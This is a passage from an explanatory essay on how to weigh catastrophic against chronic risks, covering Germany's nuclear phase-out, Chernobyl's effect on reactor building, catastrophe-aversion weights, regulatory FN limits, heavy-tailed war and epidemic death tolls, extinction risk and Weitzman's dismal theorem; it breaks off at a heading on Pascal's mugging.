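Closing reactors can kill people by raising electricity prices as well as by increasing pollution. Japan also shut down its reactors after Fukushima and replaced much of their output with fossil fuels. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, who found that electricity prices rose as a result and people used less energy. Deaths in very cold weather then increased substantially, presumably because some households heated their homes less.

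### How likely would a disaster have to be?

Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely a nuclear accident would have to be for the closures to be worth their cost. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have shut ten years later, in 2032, so the policy affected the 21 years from 2011. At $12 billion a year, it would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. If the only possible accident was one of that size, the chance of it in Germany within the 21 years would have to be one in three.

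The real chance seems to be far lower. A statistical study they cite, by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as large as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors in 2011. If German reactors were as dangerous as the average reactor, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was between about 0.4% and 1%.

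The table repeats the calculation with the published costs, converted to dollars at 2017 exchange rates. The last column assumes a 1% chance of an accident and shows how costly the accident would have to be.

| Annual cost of the closures | Cost over 21 years | Chance needed for a $750 billion accident | Accident cost needed at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion (draft) | $250 billion | 33% | $25 trillion |
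| €8 billion (published, high) | $190 billion | 25% | $19 trillion |
| €3 billion (published, low) | $71 billion | 9.5% | $7 trillion |

A German accident might well cost more than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the radioactive material out to sea. But even in the most favourable row, an accident would have to cost more than nine times the highest Fukushima estimate for the closures to break even. Officials who accepted these figures could still defend the closures as a value judgment, but they would have to treat each dollar lost in a nuclear disaster as at least nine times as bad as a dollar lost in other ways.

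Defenders of the policy doubt that such calculations capture the danger. Eco-Business' *The wisdom of Germany's nuclear phaseout* argues that no plant is secure enough to rule out a catastrophe caused by human error, terrorism or a military attack like those in Ukraine, and that no insurance policy covers the risk. The point about war is a good one, since the accident record comes mostly from peacetime. But to justify the phaseout, the chance of an attack would have to raise the total risk about tenfold, even at the lowest estimate of the policy's cost. The lack of insurance does not distinguish nuclear power from coal, because coal plants do not compensate the families of people killed by their smoke.

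The German government does not appear to have weighed the risk of a nuclear accident against the deaths from coal pollution. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports that no cost-benefit assessment supported the 2011 decision, which the authorities expected the public to welcome. The decision did not account for deaths from coal, a chronic harm. Counting them would not have required Germany to keep every reactor open, since it could also have closed its coal plants first.

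### Chernobyl and the missing reactors

Chernobyl may have had a much larger effect than Fukushima, because it came while many countries were still building reactors. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compared the growth in operating reactors in 34 countries before and after 1986. It estimated that the accident led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide and the loss of 318 million expected life years through air pollution.

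After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year than before. Multiplying that by 34 countries and 38 years gives the first figure, 389. This calculation attributes the entire slowdown to Chernobyl, although electricity demand, fuel prices and construction costs also changed. The result also depends on the method. Adjusting for national income increases the estimated drop to 0.683 reactors a year, which would mean about 880 missing reactors.

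For the second figure, they used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 to see how the air in the nearest city changed after a nuclear plant opened. They converted the improvement into a reduction in fine-particle pollution and then into a gain in life expectancy, and calculated that each plant saves 816,058 life years. Multiplying by 389 gives about 318 million life years.

This calculation multiplies 389 reactors by the 816,058 life years saved per plant, but a plant may have several reactors. If the average plant had two, the total would fall by half. The calculation also gives every missing plant the full saving, even if it would have opened only recently. It also assumes that the missing plants would have been built in places at least as densely populated as those of the existing plants.

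The German figures suggest a much smaller saving. In the draft by Jarvis and colleagues, each TWh of lost nuclear power led to about 21 deaths. A large reactor produces roughly 9 TWh a year, so if each victim loses ten years of life, one reactor running for 38 years would save about 75,000 life years. That is less than a tenth of the 816,058 in the Chernobyl calculation. Dirtier coal plants in other countries may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their total literally, and they could not estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown had prevented.

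They also found that utilities kept old reactors running longer instead of replacing them with newer designs, and that older reactors have more accidents. Building fewer reactors may therefore not have made people safer from accidents. A country that stops building reactors out of fear but keeps its existing ones may increase the risk from each of them.

### Fear, lobbying and cost

Fear clearly affected the timing of Germany's decision. The government had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier, and nothing about the reactors or the German electricity market had changed when it reversed course. Fukushima did provide some new evidence by showing that a severe accident could happen in a rich country with advanced technology, but a tsunami could not have struck Germany's inland plants.

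Germany's nuclear phase-out involved more than fear of a single disaster. *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, an account from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, mentions small incidents at German plants that contaminated lakes and rivers and weakened public trust. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues note that the Social Democrats, who had their roots in coal-mining areas, had promoted coal as an alternative to nuclear power.

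Two things gave the utilities less reason to resist the closures. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures cut nuclear plants' operating profits by $1.6 billion a year but raised coal plants' profits by about $0.7 billion. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, so they recovered part of their loss. They would also have had to pay a tax on nuclear fuel to keep the reactors open into the 2030s.

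Makarin and colleagues think that fossil-fuel interests took advantage of the fear that Chernobyl caused. The researchers compared campaign donations with 37,203 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills. Receiving more fossil-fuel money was associated with less support for nuclear power only after the accident, especially in close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident than other papers did.

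The evidence that the industry increased its donations is weaker. After Chernobyl, the share of fossil-fuel companies donating rose by about four percentage points relative to other firms, but those that donated did not give clearly larger amounts. The votes also do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have given to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

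In Britain, mining unions sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than would otherwise be expected. The average for all members was 0.02 a month. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and those sponsored by mining unions did not start speaking more about health in general, so concern for public safety alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, however, so the speeches may have had little effect on policy.

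Fear can still help explain the slowdown in nuclear investment if lobbying also contributed, because frightened voters make a lobbyist's job easier. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Fear of radiation alone would not explain that difference. But reserves also make coal and gas cheaper, which gives a country an economic reason to build fewer reactors.

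Cost is probably a large part of the reason reactor construction declined. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, so Chernobyl cannot have been why they stopped. Makarin and colleagues report that companies around the world have abandoned 90 reactors during construction since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. The expected price of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Some of the added cost came from regulators who changed their requirements during construction, and public fear may have encouraged them to do so, which makes the effects of cost and fear difficult to separate.

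*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a few statistical studies that had tried to separate the causes. In one, Matthew Fuhrmann tested accidents alongside economic development, energy security and the spread of nuclear weapons, and found that countries built more reactors as their economies developed. Some opponents of nuclear power also have objections that don't depend on a fear of meltdowns, such as its waste, which remains dangerous for thousands of years, or the risk that civilian technology could help a country build a bomb.

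Nuclear policy since Fukushima has not simply followed public fear either. Japan has returned to nuclear power. Deschenes noted in 2022 that South Korea had suspended its planned phase-out over concerns about energy security. In Germany, 81% of residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, but a majority supported nuclear power by 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis. The government still closed the last three reactors in April 2023. It had not reversed the policy by March 2026, and a restart becomes less likely as crews dismantle the plants.

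## Whether one large loss is worse than many small ones

Anyone who defends Germany's nuclear closures as a value judgment has to hold that losses in a disaster are many times worse than other losses. To judge that view on its merits, we can assume that everyone knows the probabilities and death tolls exactly. The question is then whether 3,000 deaths at once are worse than 3,000 separate deaths.

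### A weight for the size of an accident

Risk analysts have often answered with a formula in which an accident that kills N people counts as N to the power α (alpha). The yearly score of a hazard is then:

score = accidents per year × N^α

If α is 1, every death counts the same, however many others occur with it. A value above 1 represents catastrophe aversion, and a value below 1 represents catastrophe acceptance. Hazard A, which kills 30 people a year in separate accidents, scores 30 whatever α is, because 1 to any power is 1. Hazard B, which has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 3,000 people, scores 0.01 × 3,000^α.

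| α | Separate deaths that count as much as one disaster | B's yearly score | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.55 | 1/55 as much |
| 1 | 3,000 | 30 | the same |
| 1.2 | 14,900 | 149 | 5 times as much |
| 2 | 9 million | 90,000 | 3,000 times as much |

Small changes in α make a big difference when N is large. The government that can prevent either 20 expected deaths a year from B or 25 from A should choose A if α is 1, but B if α is only 1.03. An α of 2 makes B as bad as a hazard that kills 90,000 people a year, or 3% of the country's population, one at a time. It is hard to believe that anyone would consider those two hazards equally bad.

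### Disruption, recovery and saving the most lives

The usual argument for an α above 1 is that a large disaster does harm beyond the deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, destroy businesses and kill the people who would have organised the recovery. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from Sunstein, who compares a one in a million chance that 200 million Americans will die with the certainty that 200 will. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases. Sunstein would give priority to the first danger, because losing two-thirds of the population would do far more than a million times as much harm as losing 200 people.

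This is a good reason to take such a disaster more seriously, but N^α is a poor way to account for it. Disruption depends on who dies and how many remain, as with the village that loses both its doctors. The deaths of 3,000 people might cripple a small island state but leave the institutions of a country of a billion intact, yet the formula gives both disasters the same score. An analyst could instead estimate the disruption and add it to the total. Martin and Pindyck do something like this in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, which converts deaths in a catastrophe into an equivalent loss of wealth or consumption. They find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth giving up 10% or more of annual consumption, partly because a pandemic may also shrink the economy.

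Concentrating a risk can also reduce harm. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together. If one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, each member's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves up, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some will be left to mourn the others. The American president and vice president, however, fly separately because the country needs one of them to survive. If every flight has a one in a million chance of crashing, separate planes cut the chance of losing both from one in a million to one in a trillion, but nearly double the chance of losing at least one.

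The case for an α of exactly 1 is that public officials should save as many lives as they can. With an α of 1.2, a government would let nearly five people die separately to avoid one expected death from Hazard B. The families of those five could reasonably ask why their relatives counted for less. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem by multiplying the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum per life, however the deaths are grouped.

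Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, replies that governments do not maximise lives saved in any other area. Almost all public money could have been spent on extending lives instead, and few people think it wrong to spend it on other things. On this view, a government may also pay for protection from a kind of death that people particularly want to avoid. Linnerooth-Buyer adds that some people who seem averse to large death tolls really object to having no influence over their fate. If 1,000 people each face a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death, each may have some control over the outcome, but they may have no control over a single event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all. A person can prefer the separate risks without thinking that a death in a disaster is worse than any other death.

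### Keeney's argument from fairness

Ralph Keeney arrived at an α below 1 by starting from fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), he considered people who judge risks only by the number of deaths and prefer to spread a given risk evenly rather than concentrate it on a few. He proved that they must also prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a sure loss equal to the gamble's average.

Suppose a danger threatens two people. It could be certain to kill one of them and spare the other, or it could give each an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Most people would call the second arrangement fairer, but it also makes it possible for both to die.

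| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears all the risk | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Both share the risk | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 + 0.25 × 2^α |

Sharing the risk gets the lower (better) score only if 2^α is less than 2, that is, if α is below 1. With an α of 1.2, sharing scores 1.07, so by this formula it is better for one person to bear the whole risk. The same is true in larger groups, because evening out two people's independent risks always raises the chance that both will die.

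The proof depends on the risks being independent. If the two people instead draw lots to decide who dies, each still has a 50% chance, but they can never both die. This is as fair as the second row of the table and no more catastrophic than the first. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out when the conflict disappears like this. For two people, it remains whenever sharing the risk leaves the correlation between their fates unchanged or increases it. Their example is a car navigation system that spreads the risk of a crash more evenly by making up for differences in driving skill. A software fault could then make many cars crash on the same day.

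Keeney's result is stronger as an objection to N^α than as an argument that disasters matter less. Hazards A and B both give every resident the same 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, so a wish to spread risk evenly is no reason to prefer either. The result favours B only if planners must capture all their concerns in a single formula based on the number of deaths. They could instead check separately whether anyone bears too much risk and whether too many people could die at once.

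Another fairness argument does apply directly to the two hazards. Some people would rather everyone shared the same fate than have some die while others live. Rheinberger and Treich show that this attitude leads to catastrophe acceptance, since outcomes are most equal when everybody survives or nobody does. Few people would go so far as to prefer a risk of human extinction to an equal expected number of separate deaths. The attitude also makes little difference to B, because 999 out of 1,000 residents survive even in a disaster year.

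### What people choose

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones that did less harm overall. Most experiments since then have suggested the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012, and classify 13 as catastrophe acceptance, three as catastrophe aversion and three as mixed.

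In one of these studies, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. The Underground respondents may have been judging the authorities as well as the deaths. Participants in a later study by Rheinberger said that the authorities should answer for repeated small accidents, but saw rare large ones as bad luck.

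Several of the results are less informative than the count suggests. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease. One option left everyone with a 10% risk of death, and the other left half the islanders with a 5% risk and half with 15%. All but one participant chose equal risks. The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the death toll slightly more variable, but the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00. Probably nobody chose on that basis, and participants' views of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

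The choice between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one also depends on how the options are worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a hypothetical disease that threatened to kill 600 people. When the options were 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance that all 600 would die, 22% chose the certain outcome. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% did. James Druckman later described the options in terms of both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain outcome.

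Even similar questions have produced opposite answers. *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), a reply to Keeney by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, reports that most people were averse to catastrophe. Of the 118 people they asked, 100 would rather lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain than expose all 100 to independent 1 in 100 risks. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

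The type of hazard may explain some of the disagreement. In a study of electricity generation by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues, participants showed catastrophe aversion towards nuclear accidents and focused on how many people an accident would kill rather than how likely it was. Rheinberger's study of road accidents found the opposite preference and estimated α at 0.84, which would make Hazard B count for little more than a quarter as much as A. This contrast fits what psychologists have found about dread, although the two studies also differed in other ways. Officials and the public may also have different preferences. In a Swedish survey of traffic safety, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, but public administrators were evenly divided.

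Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, asked participants how much they would pay to eliminate an unlikely but very large loss of money. They offered less when the loss would affect a group than when they would bear it alone, though the probability and amount were the same. The researchers think this may help explain why societies spend too little preparing for disasters. But losing money along with others is very different from deciding how many strangers should die, so the result is at most indirect evidence about α.

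### Accidents as warnings

If most people do not object to concentrated deaths as such, something else must explain their strong reactions to some accidents. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths could explain these reactions. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. Rheinberger and Treich report that more than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%. The students' choices show no sign that they gave extra weight to large accidents.

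The researchers argue that an accident's effect on society depends largely on its signal value, meaning what it reveals about the chance and size of later accidents, apart from the harm it does. Their main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but changed nuclear power around the world. The formula N^α, where N is the number of deaths, gives it a score of zero for any positive α. In another part of the study, people who rated imaginary accidents judged the suffering mainly by the number of deaths, but their worry and their demands for preventive action depended more on what the accident revealed. They saw a partial reactor meltdown that killed one person as more of a warning than a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27.

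Hazard B illustrates how valuable such a warning may be. Suppose again that engineers think its annual chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, which makes its expected harm 111 deaths a year. If B strikes in the next year, they should raise the probability of the highest figure from 33% to about 90%, because a disaster was far more likely if that figure was right. B's expected harm then rises to 273 deaths a year. Over 19 years, the extra 162 expected deaths a year add up to more than the 3,000 people the disaster killed. A near miss that killed nobody could justify the same change if it was equally informative.

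But if the engineers had known all along that the chance was 1 in 100, they would have learned nothing from the disaster, and B's expected harm would have stayed at 30 deaths a year. Signal value is therefore no reason to count 3,000 deaths at once as worse when the probabilities are known. It is a reason to investigate surprising accidents of any size, and it justifies a strong reaction only if the accident provides new information about the hazard.

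### How regulators set limits

Regulators of dangerous industrial sites have had to choose numbers while this debate continued. Many use a frequency-severity limit, also called an FN limit, which sets the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form:

frequency of accidents with N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ N^α

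C sets how strict the limit is for a single death, and α sets how quickly it tightens as the death toll rises. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and 100 times rarer if α is 2.

The Dutch limit for industrial sites has a C of 1 in 1,000 per year and an α of 2. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives a single point instead of a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. To compare the two rules at other death tolls, the table extends the British point using an α of 1.

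| Deaths | British limit per year, extended from 50 deaths | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

At 50 deaths the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter. On this extension, a factor of 10 comes from a stricter starting point for single deaths and a factor of 50 from the higher α. TU Delft attributes the steeper slope to public aversion to large numbers of deaths. Most of the experiments do not support that explanation, although the disruption caused by large accidents might still justify some extra strictness.

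The British figure goes back instead to a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements to the plants and a discussion in Parliament, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE treats the resulting limit as a guideline and warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

The two limits also work differently in practice. Dutch authorities use theirs as a reference and must justify accepting a site's risk whether or not it exceeds the limit. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), a comparison of the two countries, warns that even identical figures can mean different things in different legal and historical contexts. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that the Dutch criteria cover both existing and new situations, while the British ones it describes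 concern the risk to individuals in new developments near existing plants. The 500-fold difference between the limits therefore does not mean that Dutch residents are 500 times safer.

FN limits can also give odd results, because a site fails if it exceeds the line at any one point. Under the extended British limit, a site whose only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 9,000 years fails, though its expected harm is 0.011 deaths a year. Another site could have an accident that kills 100 people once in 11,000 years, one that kills 10 once in 1,250 years and one that kills a single person once in 125 years. This site passes because it stays under the line everywhere, but its expected harm is 0.025 deaths a year, more than twice as much. So applying even a limit with an α of 1 does not necessarily save the most lives. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis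 in theory.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a rule that takes account of every possible death toll. The rule adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths a year across the country and compares the total with a limit that depends on how voluntary the risk is. For a risk like driving, the limit is 100. If Hazard A's toll varies randomly around 30 deaths a year, its standard deviation is about 5.5, so it scores 46 and passes. Hazard B has a standard deviation of about 298, so it scores about 925 and fails. B would fail even if the rule added only a quarter of a standard deviation, but both hazards would pass if the rule counted only expected deaths.

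## When the worst cases make up most of the expected harm

A planner who counts every death equally may still have good reason to concentrate on catastrophes. Hazard B killed exactly 3,000 people every time it struck, but real wars, epidemics and floods vary enormously in size. For some of these hazards, a few extreme events account for most of the deaths. To save as many lives as possible, the planner then has to focus mostly on events that almost never happen.

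### How a heavy tail works

A hazard has a heavy tail when rare extreme events make up a large share of the total harm. The usual mathematical model is a power law. If m is the smallest loss that counts as an event, then

chance that an event's loss exceeds x × m = x^−a

The exponent a describes how quickly large losses become rare. It is a fact about the hazard, whereas the α of the earlier formula N^α is a judgment about how much large accidents matter. If a is 1, losses ten times larger are ten times rarer. If a is above 1, the share of expected harm that comes from losses above x × m is

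share = x^(1−a)

This result comes from dividing the expected loss from events with losses above x × m, which is m × x^(1−a) × a/(a−1), by the expected loss from all events, which is m × a/(a−1).

The table applies both formulas to a hazard whose smallest events kill 10 people. An x of 1,000 then means more than 10,000 deaths.

| a | Median event | Chance that an event kills more than 10,000 | Share of expected deaths from such events |
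|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19 deaths | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 18 deaths | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 16 deaths | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 14 deaths | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |

The typical event is nearly the same in every row, but the right policy depends on a. When a is 1.1, a planner who ignored the deadliest one in 2,000 events would ignore half of the expected deaths. When a is 1.5, the same planner could concentrate on ordinary events and miss only a very small share of the expected deaths.

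Expected harm therefore depends heavily on the tail, which is hard to estimate from a short record. If a is 1.1, a record of 100 events has a 95% chance of containing none with more than 10,000 deaths. An analyst can still estimate a from the smaller events, but with 100 of them the margin of error is about 0.2. At 1.3, the largest events would account for about an eighth of the expected deaths. At 0.9, the average loss would be infinite, so the formula for their share would no longer work.

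Heavy tails can arise when losses grow by multiplying. Suppose an epidemic has killed 10 people, and each time its toll doubles, it has the same chance of doubling again. If that chance is 35%, a is about 1.5. If it is 47%, a is about 1.1, and above 50% a drops below 1. A small change in how easily the disease spreads can therefore greatly change how much of the expected harm comes from the worst epidemics. Taleb (2020) similarly argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that growth rates can vary within fairly narrow limits while the resulting death tolls follow a power law. Road deaths don't multiply in this way because one crash does not usually cause others.

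### Wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson counted deaths from deliberate killing between about 1820 and 1950, from single murders to world wars. According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), the two world wars caused about 36 million of these deaths, or 60%. Killings with one to three victims caused 9.7 million, and everything in between caused less than a quarter of the total. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for wars between states since 1823, compared with 16.6 million for the Second World War.

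Later researchers have estimated *a* for several kinds of disaster. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) used the 51 largest wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) went back to the first century and included civil wars. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) used death tolls from epidemics since 429 BC, while *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used epidemic deaths per year as a share of world population from 1600 to 1945. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) fitted a curve to terrorist attacks that killed at least 10 people.

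| Events | Source | a | Chance that an event above a given size is at least ten times that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | Clauset | 0.53 | 30% |
| All armed conflicts | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 22% |
| Epidemics, by deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 24% |
| Epidemics, by deaths per head per year | Marani and colleagues | 0.71 | 19% |
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 1.4 | 4% |

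Terrorism has the lightest tail of the five. At an a of 1.4, attacks with more than 10,000 deaths would account for only 6% of the expected deaths from attacks that kill 10 or more. September 11 accounts for more than four fifths of the American deaths in the Cato Institute's count, but worldwide, terrorists have killed many people in smaller attacks. The estimate is of little use for nuclear or biological terrorism, because the data contain so few attacks with such weapons.

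For wars and epidemics, a is below 1, so the fitted curves have no finite average. Real death tolls do have one, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive. But if war deaths followed a power law with an a of 0.67 up to the size of the world population, more than half of the expected deaths would come from wars that killed at least a tenth of humanity. That is about ten times the death toll of the Second World War and more than any war on record has killed, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond anything historians have observed.

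Because a death toll cannot exceed the world population, Cirillo and Taleb rescale the tolls so that this limit becomes infinite, fit a power law to the rescaled figures, and convert the result back into deaths. For conflicts that would kill more than 145,000 people in today's population, they calculate a true average of 37 million deaths, about twice the recorded average. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the same method raises the average from 13.9 million to 20.1 million.

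In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) disputes using a power law for epidemics. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics just as well and has a finite average. The power law is a competitive fit only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, and the estimated value of a keeps rising as smaller epidemics are left out.

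This objection makes less practical difference than it seems to, because the two sides disagree about the shape of the curve but both shapes imply that the raw record underestimates the average death toll. On Corral's fitted curve, half of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than 13 billion people, which is impossible. Leaving out every epidemic larger than the world population gives an average of roughly 11 million deaths, compared with 7 million by Cirillo and Taleb's method and 4.9 million in the raw record.

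Even a long record may not establish the shape of the distribution's tail. Clauset and Woodard had data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the September 11 attack on New York, repeatedly resampled the rest, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large during those 40 years. A power law gave about 30%, or 35% when they estimated from the data where the tail began. Two other curves that fitted acceptably gave 19% and 11%. None of the curves made the attack extremely unlikely, but the highest estimate was about three times the lowest.

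A further difficulty is that the frequency of disasters can change. The historical record is too short to tell whether war has become less likely, though many people see evidence of a "long peace" in it. There were only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. In Clauset's simulations, a spell at least as peaceful occurred 62% of the time even though the underlying risk never changed. The pattern since 1940 would have to last another century to become statistically convincing.

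The evidence of change is better for epidemics. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza could be expected about once every 91 years at the time, but only once every 400 years at the rate of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would fall to 127 years.

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that comparing deaths from pandemics with deaths from car crashes is a common and damaging error. They are right about recorded deaths, since one pandemic can undo the impression left by decades of low figures. But expected deaths can still be compared in principle, and Cirillo and Taleb themselves try to estimate them with their corrected averages. A heavy-tailed hazard can also be less harmful than a chronic one if it strikes rarely enough.

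### Extinction and the break-even probability

Survivors of most disasters can rebuild and change their precautions. A planner has a reason to wait before risking a loss that would allow neither. Suppose flooding a valley for a reservoir would bring a gain of $10 million if the valley is ordinary or a loss of $8 million if it contains something irreplaceable, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an expected gain of $1 million. If a year's study would show which kind of valley it is, waiting has an expected gain of $5 million, minus the cost of the study and the delay. But irreversibility alone does not justify giving catastrophes priority over chronic harms, because every road death is irreversible too.

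Extinction differs from other catastrophes because it leaves nobody to recover. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. In deaths alone, the step from peace to 99% is 99 times as large as the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because the survivors of the first war could have descendants for hundreds of millions of years.

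In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value of reducing extinction risk. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10^16 future lives of normal length. Reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. The argument assumes that failing to create future people is a loss comparable to the deaths of existing people. Many philosophers reject that assumption because someone who never exists cannot be deprived of anything.

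One can set the dispute aside by counting only people who are alive now. There are about 8.3 billion of them, and the World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year. The yearly chance of extinction at which expected deaths equal road deaths is

1.19 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000

Over a century, this adds up to a chance of about 1.4%. If the true chance of extinction is higher, then the expected deaths from extinction exceed those from traffic, even if future generations are given no weight and a death in a catastrophe is treated as no worse than any other. Many AI researchers put the chance from AI alone above 1.4%, though their estimates may not be reliable.

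One of the few comparisons based on data uses a conference abstract by Marani and colleagues. They estimate that if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive, a pandemic killing most of the world's population would occur at least once in 12,000 years on average. Even if it killed only half of humanity, it would account for about 350,000 expected deaths a year, a little under a third of the road toll. But a disease that killed half of humanity within a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their data. The estimate assumes that the curve fitted to those data still holds at that intensity.

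As with terrorism and road deaths, comparing the size of two dangers does not show where money would do the most good. A programme that prevented 1% of road deaths would save 11,900 lives a year. To match that, a programme to prevent extinction would have to lower the yearly chance of extinction by about 1.4 in a million. A trial can show whether a road safety measure works, but no experiment could detect such a small change in extinction risk.

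### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009, with climate change as the main example, that a heavy tail can make ordinary cost-benefit analysis fail completely. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines uncertainty about how bad the future could be with the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who is poor.

Suppose that a dollar becomes 100 times as valuable whenever income falls to a tenth of its previous level, a standard assumption in economics. Suppose also that there is a small chance of such a fall, and that each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely:

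| Future income, compared with today | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the last, so the sum has no limit. Society should apparently give up almost everything it has today to guarantee the future one extra dollar. This result depends on giving large losses more weight than their size alone would, so it is a stronger claim than the point about power laws and expected deaths.

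William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that the choice of probability curve matters but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the harm from losing income must grow without limit as income approaches zero. People do not behave as if ruin were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of death for small conveniences. Societies can also learn and change course before the worst happens.

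If income in the table cannot fall below a hundredth of today's level, the sum stops at 11, and if the limit is a thousandth, it stops at 111. Weitzman accepted that some such limit must exist, and suggested basing it on how much people would pay to avoid extinction. But the answer then depends mostly on where one sets the limit, which data on ordinary losses cannot determine. Nordhaus's reply therefore makes the sum finite but does not provide a reliable value for it.

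### Pascal's mugging

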